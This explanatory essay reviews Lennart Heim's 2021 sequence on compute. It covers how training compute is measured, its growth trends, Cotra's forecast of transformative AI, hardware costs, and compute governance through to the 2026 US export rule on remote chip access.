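# Lennart Heim's "Transformative AI and Compute" (2021) as an introduction to compute governance

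## What the sequence is and how it explains compute

*Transformative AI and Compute* is a sequence of four posts and a summary that Lennart Heim published in autumn 2021 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites with a good deal of research on AI risk. It is about computing power, or "compute", which is one of the main inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Heim wanted to know how much of AI's progress came from compute, and what he could learn from compute about the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also makes an early case for compute governance, which means monitoring, restricting or promoting access to compute to influence how people develop and use AI.

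The work began as a summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a Stanford University programme on threats to humanity's survival. Heim's mentors were Ashwin Acharya of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and Michael Andregg of the company Fathom Radiant. Heim spent roughly 300 hours on the research and writing, and described the project as a way to test his interest in the topic and his fit for it. That is why it surveys the whole subject instead of settling one narrow question. He had trained in electrical engineering and worked on fitting machine-learning models onto small devices, and he was more confident in his views on hardware than in what hardware trends imply for AI timelines.

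Heim posted the summary and Part 1 on 23 September 2021 and Part 3 on 14 October, according to the listing on the EA Forum's *Compute governance* page. Part 4 followed on 28 November. Part 1 covers what compute is and how much of it AI systems have used. In Part 2, Heim analyses a well-known forecast of transformative AI and looks at where more or cheaper compute might come from. In the much shorter Part 3, he argues that compute may be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. Part 4, which Heim described as "more of a draft", is an appendix of research questions, notes on metrics and a list of AI hardware startups. The reading list with the same title is a separate document. When a reader of the LessWrong copy of Part 1 complained that it contained little new, Heim agreed that it was mostly a recap and said the newest thing in it was an updated trend.

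### Operations, rates and bottlenecks

Heim defines compute as the manipulation of information, and people use the word for two quantities. One is the number of basic operations a computer has carried out, usually measured in FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). The other is the speed at which a computer works, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Finding the quickest route from A to B might take 10 million operations. Heim compares that amount to a distance, because the time it takes depends on the speed of the computer, just as the time a trip takes depends on the vehicle.

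The distinction between an amount of compute and a rate sounds trivial, but people still confuse the two, partly because of the notation. Heim wrote "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPs/s" or "FLOPS" for the rate. A newcomer to compute governance commented on LessWrong that this was confusing and asked Heim to update the posts with the clearer notation he had since proposed. Another unit, the petaflop/s-day, is an amount despite the "/s" in its name. It equals 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Heim himself misstated it in a footnote to Part 1 until a reader pointed out the mistake.

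Heim explains what limits the rate of computation by reducing a computer to three parts. The logic performs the operations, the memory stores the numbers before and after each operation, and the interconnect moves them between the two. Any of these parts can slow down the others. In modern computers, the logic is often idle because it can process numbers faster than the interconnect delivers them.

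Suppose a chip's logic can perform 100 trillion FLOP/s, its interconnect delivers 1 trillion bytes per second, and the program performs 20 operations on every byte. The interconnect then delivers only enough data for 20 trillion FLOP/s, so the logic is idle four-fifths of the time. Doubling the speed of the interconnect would double the output, but doubling the speed of the logic would not change it. In general, a chip's maximum speed on a program is the smaller of its logic's peak rate and its interconnect's rate multiplied by the operations per byte. Engineers call this the roofline model, and Heim points to it in Part 4. He also notes there that when Nvidia moved from its V100 chip to the A100, it doubled the speed of the on-board memory connection and improved the links between boards, but barely raised the chip's performance on standard 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

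The FLOP/s on a data sheet is a maximum, and the share of it that a real program reaches is called utilisation. Heim notes that ten processors rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s each will not deliver 100 trillion together, because they lose time communicating and few programs divide up perfectly. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Heim discusses in Part 2, assumed a utilisation of about one third. Chips also handle 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, so a speed quoted without the number format means little.

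Heim considered compute the easiest input to AI to measure. It is surely easier to measure than the quality of data or ideas, but his appendix shows that measuring it can still be difficult. Most of the difficulties concern the rate at which chips perform operations. The total number of operations used in training is easier to estimate, because anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can roughly calculate it, whatever chips were used.

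### Training, inference and the case of GPT-3

Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers, and inference means running the trained model to get outputs. Heim uses "compute used" to mean the compute for the final training run, which sets the model's weights. This excludes the earlier trial runs, of which he says there are usually dozens to hundreds.

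GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, serves well as an example. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the computer works out how to adjust every weight, and this takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. Together that makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

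6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The ten processors, running at a third of their rated speed, would need about 300 years to train GPT-3. (In Part 4, Heim puts GPT-3 at 3.64 × 10²³ FLOP. The training run comes to about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, so he may have used the digits from that figure by mistake.) The factor of 6 also depends on a counting convention. Hardware often performs a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, and Heim warns that some people count this as one FLOP and others as two.

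Inference needs no backward pass. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 175 billion × 1,000, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as about 900 million such answers. Heim argues that this matters for governance because anyone who steals a trained model can run it with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

However, Heim's explanation of the gap is wrong for models like GPT-3. He writes that training usually requires "thousands of backward passes" for a single input, but GPT-3 went over any given piece of its training text a few times at most. Its training took so much compute because there was so much text, and each token took three times as much compute as it does at inference.

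The footnote to the same passage has held up much better. Heim notes that inference probably accounts for most of the compute AI uses overall, because people run a deployed model over and over. The GPT-3 figures support this. If 100 million people each asked for one 1,000-token answer a day, generating the answers would use more compute in nine days than training the model did.

### How fast training compute has grown

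Part 1 updates the trend from a famous 2018 graph by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI. They had estimated the compute used to train 15 AI systems and found that the amount in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Heim joined Jaime Sevilla and others who were building a larger public dataset, which held 57 systems from 1957 to 2021 by the time of Part 1. The team estimated many of the figures itself because most publications did not disclose them. The data gave a doubling time of 6.2 months for 2012 to mid-2021.

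Such differences in doubling time compound into much larger differences in growth. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, or about 11.5 for OpenAI's figure and 3.8 for Heim's. Over five years the factors are about 200,000 and 800, so someone in 2021 who projected the wrong trend to 2026 would have missed by a factor of about 250.

Over the period OpenAI studied, from the image classifier AlexNet to the game-playing system AlphaZero, Heim's data gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to OpenAI's result. This is only weak confirmation, because Heim's dataset included OpenAI's systems and, going by the counts he gives, hardly any others from those years. The difference between Heim's overall result and OpenAI's must therefore come mostly from the 28 systems released afterwards. Only three systems in the whole dataset (AlphaStar, Meena and GPT-3)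 had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, the top entry on OpenAI's graph, and groundbreaking ones such as AlphaFold had used less than earlier systems.

A reader on the EA Forum suspected that the two trends differed because OpenAI and Heim's team had selected systems differently. OpenAI chose well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Heim's team chose publications that were important, highly cited, or set a record on a common benchmark. Selecting systems for their high compute should produce a steeper trend. Heim replied that the two sets of criteria were roughly equivalent if one excluded models built for efficiency, such as those meant to run on smartphones, and that the 6.2-month doubling time already excluded them. With them included, the doubling time was about 7 months.

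Heim added that only one or two such models were involved, but they account for the difference between a doubling time of 6.2 months and one of 7 months. Over five years, that reduces growth from about 800 times to about 380. Heim told another reader in the comments on the summary that the gap from OpenAI's figure was probably a mixture of selection and a real slowdown. He declined to interpret the trend further, and warned against both expecting OpenAI's pace to return and assuming that new systems would stop using more compute.

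*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) soon extended the dataset beyond the sequence, analysing 123 systems, and credited Heim's Stanford fellowship for part of the work. The researchers found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010 it doubled about every six months. They also identified a separate group of very large models from big companies, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. These models used about a hundred times as much training compute as the rest, and the amount doubled around every ten months.

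Separating the two groups also let Sevilla and colleagues explain the earlier disagreement. Amodei and Hernandez had fitted one line to a small sample that mixed the groups, and the large models late in the period made that line steeper. The researcher Alex Lyzhov had argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 took only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was an outlier. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged, however, that they had sorted models into the two groups by intuition and justified the sorting afterwards, and that with so few large models the slower doubling might be noise.

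Later data suggest that Heim's 6.2-month doubling time was about right or, if anything, slightly too long. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by Epoch AI, the research group that carries on this work, recommends summarizing recent growth as a factor of 4 to 5 a year, which means doubling every five to six months. Epoch found similar rates for notable models in general, the most compute-intensive models, the top language models and the leading companies' best models.

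| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 200,000× |
| Heim, 2012–2021, without efficient models | 6.2 months | 3.8× | about 800× |
| Heim, with efficient models | about 7 months | 3.3× | about 380× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, most models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× | about 1,500× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | about 70× |
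| Epoch AI, later estimate | 5 to 6 months | 4–5× | about 1,000–3,100× |

The quantity all these studies measure has become dated. GPT-3's final training run consisted of predicting text, and the formula above captures the compute it used. Developers now follow that stage with heavy reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Generating those attempts is inference that happens during training, and a count of parameters and training tokens misses much of the compute involved. Heim recognized part of this in a footnote to Part 1, where he observes that compute produces the training data in reinforcement learning.

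Use of the models has also changed, because reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. If a GPT-3 answer took 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, only 9 million answers would use as much compute as the training run. Training compute also can't predict a single level of ability for a model that does better when it has longer to work. The EA Forum page lists several essays on these changes that Toby Ord posted in February 2026, including "Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance". The final training run still gives a rough idea of a developer's scale, but it is a poor measure for comparing a 2020 model with a 2026 one.

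### Whether compute drives capability

Growth in training compute matters mainly if it makes systems more capable. Heim thought that experts broadly agreed it did, and he thought compute had mattered at least as much as data or algorithms over the previous decade. The evidence he collected in Part 1 varies in quality.

Heim begins with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems and gained in the short run, but that methods using more computation, above all search and learning, later outperformed those systems. The essay is an insider's account of the field's history and has been influential, but Sutton generalises from cases he remembers and gives no estimate of how much capability a given increase in compute should produce.

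The scaling hypothesis goes further. In the strong form that Heim quotes from the writer Gwern Branwen, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge by itself. Heim's main evidence is the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. This single comparison cannot separate the effect of compute from that of data, because OpenAI increased the training data along with the size of the model. Much better evidence existed by 2021. Researchers studying "scaling laws" had trained series of models at different sizes and found that prediction error fell in a regular way as compute grew. Heim mentions this work in one sentence of his conclusion. It deserved more, although lower prediction error does not necessarily mean that a model can do a useful task.

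A 2016 survey of AI researchers recorded how much they believed progress depended on cheaper hardware, but it did not measure the effect of compute itself. Respondents were told that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper in ten years, and were asked how much less progress they would have expected had it become only 5 times cheaper. The median answer was 50%. Anyone who believed that progress tracks the logarithm of hardware cost would have answered 46%, because on a logarithmic scale a fall by a factor of 5 is 54% as large as a fall by a factor of 20. The closeness of the two figures does not show that the typical respondent attributed nearly all progress to cheaper hardware. The question itself mentioned that 5 was "around half as far on a log scale", which suggested an answer near 50%, and respondents also thought that slower growth in other inputs, such as data and research effort,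 would have reduced progress.

Heim's view that compute was a major driver of AI progress was sound, and the scaling experiments alone would have supported it. It was much less clear whether compute mattered more than algorithms. He cites OpenAI researchers who found large gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that newer methods needed far less compute to reach the same performance. Those researchers said they were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

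Heim also thought that compute, unlike data and algorithms, could not be used to build safety into a system. Developers can choose less biased data or design algorithms that follow human intentions better, but they can only use more or less compute, and more of it tends to make systems more capable whether or not they are safe. He thought its value for safety lay in controlling who had access to it. All this depends on compute staying important. In a comment on Part 3, a reader asked how certain he was that publicly funded research groups would need far more money for compute to keep up. Heim stood by the prediction, but said he would change his mind given more evidence that algorithmic innovation was the stronger driver of progress.

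## Compute as a way to forecast AI progress

The balance between compute and algorithms also affects how well AI progress can be forecast from compute. In Part 2 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim examines the most detailed forecast he knew of, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute a developer would need to train a transformative model and how much one could afford in each future year. Her forecast was the probability that a developer could afford the required compute by a given year, which passed 50% in the early 2050s.

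### Cotra's model and a worked example

Cotra estimated the required compute from biological comparisons, or "anchors". One anchor is the computation in a human lifetime. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a middling estimate, its first billion seconds (about 32 years) amount to 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times GPT-3's training run. At the other extreme is the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history. Cotra put most of her weight on estimates in between, for neural networks that compute as much per second as a brain but need far more examples to learn. Training such a network takes:

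operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term, the "time horizon", is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. All else equal, learning from day-long examples takes 86,400 times as much compute as learning from one-second examples. Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and reserved 10% for the possibility that they were all too low.

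Heim does not judge these estimates. He analyses the other half of the model, which is about how much compute a developer can afford:

effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic factor

The algorithmic factor is the number of 2020 FLOP that one FLOP is worth in a later year, thanks to better methods. Cotra expected each of the three factors to grow exponentially for a while and then level off.

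Suppose FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, or 16-fold in ten years. Suppose also that spending on the largest training run rises from $1 million to $1 billion over the same period, a factor of 1,000, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2.5 years, the middle of Cotra's range, which gives another factor of 16. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 16 × 1,000 × 16, or 256,000.

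Heim left algorithmic progress out of scope, except for Cotra's assumption and one measurement. The measurement came from "AI and Efficiency", in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet had been in 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the compute needed halved every 16 months on average.

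Cotra took this as her main evidence but assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that did not exist yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her forecasting model.

Progress turned out to be faster than either figure. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, uses Epoch AI's data to put it at a factor of 3.0 a year, or a halving about every 7.6 months. With hardware and spending as before, the choice of halving time changes the ten-year result enormously:

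| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | Gain from algorithms in ten years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 16× | 256,000× |
| 16 months | about 180× | about 2.9 million× |
| 7.6 months | about 59,000× | about 940 million× |

If algorithms improve at the fastest rate, they contribute more than hardware and spending combined. Ten years at that rate would bring almost all the algorithmic progress that Cotra thought possible in total, which was between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.

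### Why compute gets cheaper

Heim is most confident about hardware, and he begins by warning against using Moore's law as a measure of chip speed. The law describes the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip. Extra transistors can provide more memory or more processing cores, but they don't automatically make a chip faster. The speed of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, kept up with Moore's law until about 2005 and then fell behind. Anyone who looked only at CPUs would have concluded that AI's training compute was growing almost entirely because of bigger budgets.

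Anyone who drew that conclusion would have missed the switch to graphics processors (GPUs), which AlexNet made popular in 2012. A GPU has many units working in parallel, which suits neural networks because their main operation, matrix multiplication, can be split into independent parts. Heim orders chips from most flexible to most efficient: CPUs, GPUs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture, and chips built for a single application.

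Developing specialised chips is worth the cost only for applications with enough demand. Heim borrows Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth's idea that these applications move into a "fast lane" while the rest stay in the slow lane on general-purpose processors. In his example, Bitcoin mining, miners compute one function repeatedly, so specialised chips are orders of magnitude more efficient and nobody can compete without them. (Heim names the function as SHA-1, but Bitcoin uses SHA-256.) AI has no single function of this kind, so Heim was unsure how far specialisation would go, but he expected AI to be in the fast lane.

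Google's TPU, which Heim mentions as a step towards specialised chips, is now mass-produced. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which together have as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

Heim also summarises Cotra's account of how compute could become about 144 times cheaper in 20 years. More efficient transistors contribute only a factor of 3, while chips designed for deep learning, with less precise arithmetic and faster communication, contribute a factor of 6. Three further factors of 2 depend mostly on progress slowing down. Manufacturers could then spread their research costs over more years, buyers could use a chip for longer before it became obsolete, and larger volumes and finer optimisation would cut costs further. Together, these factors (3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2) would double the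 compute available per dollar every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the 2.5 years in Cotra's main forecast.

Heim concludes that hardware "will first get better and then get cheaper", so the price of compute can keep falling even if chip design stalls. This is plausible, but the second stage has not begun. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described chips as costing tens of thousands of dollars each, with demand exceeding supply. Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that talking to an expert could change her mind.

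### Problems with FLOP per dollar

Forecasters usually measure the price of compute by dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its purchase price. Appendix B of *Transformative AI and Compute* gives several reasons to distrust this figure. Because real programs often wait for data, a chip with faster memory and the same logic can be much more useful without improving peak FLOP/s per dollar. The figure can also overstate progress. If a manufacturer adds faster 8-bit arithmetic, the figure goes up, but a developer who needs 16-bit numbers gains nothing. Heim recommended measuring how long chips take to complete standard AI workloads instead.

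Epoch AI has since built an index for inference that includes memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit compute worldwide grew only 2.6-fold, so a forecast based on peak FLOP/s would have missed much of the growth.

Leaving out running costs has mattered less. Heim calculated that electricity for a $200,000 to $300,000 Nvidia system would cost about $6,800 a year, or 2% to 3% of the purchase price, though he suspected that cooling and staff might make running costs matter more. (He attributes these figures to a single A100, but they fit a server with eight of them.) Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, or about 2% of the upfront cost.

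A more serious problem was that developers published too little about their training runs. Heim asked them to disclose the compute, number format, hardware, utilisation and rough cost of each final training run, and suggested that conferences could require it. Without such data, he could not tell how much of the growth in training compute came from better hardware and how much from higher spending. The split matters because spending can't keep rising indefinitely. He guessed that hardware was improving faster than Moore's law, in which case growth could last longer than the pessimists expected.

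Spending now seems to account for the larger part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, which is not far below the growth in training compute. However, these figures cover each company's total compute spending, and the share that goes into the largest training run may have changed.

### How far spending can rise

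Heim cites Ryan Carey's 2018 warning that, if the trend continued, a single training run would cost 1% of US GDP within 3.5 to 10 years. He also cites Thompson and colleagues, who in 2020 called the trend "economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable". Cotra also used 1% of GDP as her ceiling on spending, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each cost around 0.5% of GDP for about four years. The most expensive published training run in Heim's account, AlphaStar's, cost roughly $1 million.

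US GDP is now a little over $30 trillion, so the ceiling for one run is about $300 billion. The industry's total investment is much larger. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year. But this money buys buildings and chips that will train many models and serve customers for years, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of one run.

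A developer's total compute spending gives a tighter limit on the cost of a single run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even if the company put a full year of spending at that rate into one run, the run would cost about $40 billion, roughly an eighth of the ceiling.

Spending has therefore grown for longer than the word "unsustainable" suggested, but Carey's arithmetic still holds. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass $300 billion in early 2028, when Carey's ten years end. Anyone who forecasts that training compute will keep growing at its recent rate into the 2030s has to assume that one company will spend several percent of US GDP or that hardware will improve much faster than it has so far.

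### What went wrong with the 2050s

Alexander's retrospective relies on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Their forecasts for spending and FLOP per dollar were close. They didn't account for developers also training for longer, but their largest error was expecting algorithms to improve by 30% a year instead of 200%, which explains about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

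Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year in 12. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030. Alexander is impressed that this matches current opinion, but current opinion could be wrong too. Nobody can check the requirement until transformative AI arrives.

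The algorithmic factor is also more uncertain than a single estimate implies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. They found that better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of only 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed halved about every 13 months, much more slowly than in Epoch AI's data.

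The size of the models may explain the difference, since even the largest used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as models grow. In his made-up example, a technique saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. In that case, the factors in the formula aren't independent, because a bigger budget also makes the algorithms more valuable.

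Some critics think Cotra's whole method was at fault. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that averaging several guesses helps only if each of them has some connection to the answer. Its main example is the evolution anchor, because over 90% of that anchor's computation took place in nematode worms, which has no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent. Alexander had replied to this kind of objection that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor based on a human brain with a time horizon of hours to days. The critic responds that an economist could use the same defence for a forecast that included both the Second Coming and an alien landing.

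The reply also attributes much of the recent speed-up to reasoning models. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter defended Cotra on this point, arguing that longer reasoning had given the field about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so training compute still matters most in the long run.

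Cotra's defenders have the better case on affordability, the half that Heim analysed. She predicted the growth in spending when such spending seemed extravagant, and correcting one input would have brought her forecast close to today's expectations. The critics are right that the anchors remain untested. The model also understated the uncertainty in its inputs. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had objected that it used a fixed value for algorithmic efficiency instead of a range.

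### Cheaper answers and falling loss in 2026

Prices have fallen so quickly that the argument that reasoning will stay too expensive looks weak. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop and much faster than average.

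Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another, and an earlier Epoch AI range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Cheaper hardware cannot explain a 13-fold fall, because Roodman and Bye found that the price of compute had fallen only a sixth as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.5-fold a year.

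These are the costs of running models, so they don't show that training a new frontier model has become 13 times cheaper. A forecast like Cotra's estimates when the first developer can afford to train a model with a given ability, but not how soon everyone else can afford to use it. An estimate of that delay based on hardware prices alone would have been far too long.

Evidence also comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. Cotra, who now works at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, analysed these data there with two colleagues. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell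 by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that its models assign to the correct next token is now rising by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. Developers must therefore have increased compute very quickly, found much better methods, or both. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the steep line mostly reflects OpenAI catching up rather than a lasting acceleration, and so should not be extrapolated. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of research at once. The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares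 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the code sample was small and that Toby Ord suspects an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

The flat part of the curve is also a problem for forecasts from compute. Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came mainly from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A forecaster who followed only pretraining would have expected almost no progress.

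Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and also pointed out that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress loss therefore misses. At the same pretraining loss, reasoning models whose weights anyone can download still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether this result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

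## Compute as a means of governing AI

Heim wanted better forecasts of compute partly to inform policy. In Part 3 of *Transformative AI and Compute*, he spends only a few paragraphs explaining why he thinks compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, drawing on a list of research ideas by Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier.

### The argument in 2021

Supercomputers fill buildings the size of football fields and need huge amounts of electricity and cooling water, so their owners cannot easily hide them. A few cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google, own much of the hardware, and in 2021 Google rented out its best AI chips but did not sell them. The supply chain for the chips is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, then made all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A regulator who wants to know who is training large models therefore has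 fairly few sites and firms to watch.

In Part 1, Heim starts from the premise that no kind of compute is safer than another. This holds for the operations themselves, because safe and unsafe models use the same multiplications. But safety researchers need compute too, and in Part 3 Heim urges engineers to join safety-minded organisations and help them run gigantic models. A rule that cut everyone's compute would also cut that of safety researchers, but Heim proposed restricting access only for "less cautious actors".

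Heim reported that people in AI governance mostly agreed on this goal, though not on particular policies, and that he found no such agreement about the other inputs to AI. He based this on some initial research and conversations in what was then a small field. The agreement looks weaker in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with 18 co-authors. They say that they "vary significantly in their views" on which of the policies they describe, if any, would be desirable.

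### The argument in 2024

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on four of its properties. It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because two companies can't use the same chip at once, whereas they can each use a copy of the same dataset or trained model. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply is also concentrated, because very few firms can design and make the most advanced chips.

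Most of this was already in Heim's posts, though less well organised. The paper mainly adds an account of what governments could do with compute once they control it. They could gain visibility into AI development, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of AI chips. They could change the allocation of compute by subsidising useful projects, sharing it more widely between countries or slowing AI progress as a whole. They could also use compute for enforcement, for example by limiting how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can combine a large number of them into a cluster fit for training. Another option is to require several parties to approve a risky training run before the hardware will carry it out.

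Allocation goes well beyond Heim's 2021 proposal, which was mainly about denying people compute. But many of the enforcement ideas were far from ready, and the paper acknowledges that some still needed fundamental research.

Sastry and colleagues also discuss the dangers, which Part 3 hardly touches. Monitoring what people do on rented chips could invade their privacy. A regulator that collects the details of every large training run becomes a target for spies. Licences could keep out new competitors and slow a growing industry, and established companies might capture the licensing body. Control over compute also gives power to whoever holds it, which is hard to avoid because the policy relies on having only a few points of control.

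The paper's safeguards include exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, regularly reviewing the list of controlled technologies, and using compute controls only for risks that governments must prevent in advance. These safeguards would protect most people's privacy, but they do much less to limit the concentration of power among the most powerful governments and companies.

### Export controls

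In a footnote to Part 3, Heim called it "somewhat likely" that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly, and thought they might legally classify it as weapons within decades. The first prediction came true just under a year later, on 7 October 2022, when the United States prohibited sales of the chips most relevant to AI and advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese organisations. It updated the rules the following year. AI chips have not been legally classified as weapons, and still come under the export regulations for commercial goods with military uses.

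Policy has changed direction several times since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and the weights of some models, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the government banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, to China, then allowed them in return for a 15% fee, as ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* recounts. In January 2026 it made it possible again to sell the more powerful H200 to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that Congress was meanwhile becoming more interested in restricting Chinese access to chips over the internet, and called these mixed signals.

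That access was a large gap in the controls, because a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced a rule against such remote access in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

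The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800 and the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At a third of their rated speed, these would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, enough to train GPT-3 about 25 times. The limit is strict by the standards of 2026, although a Chinese company could presumably still rent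 smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres.

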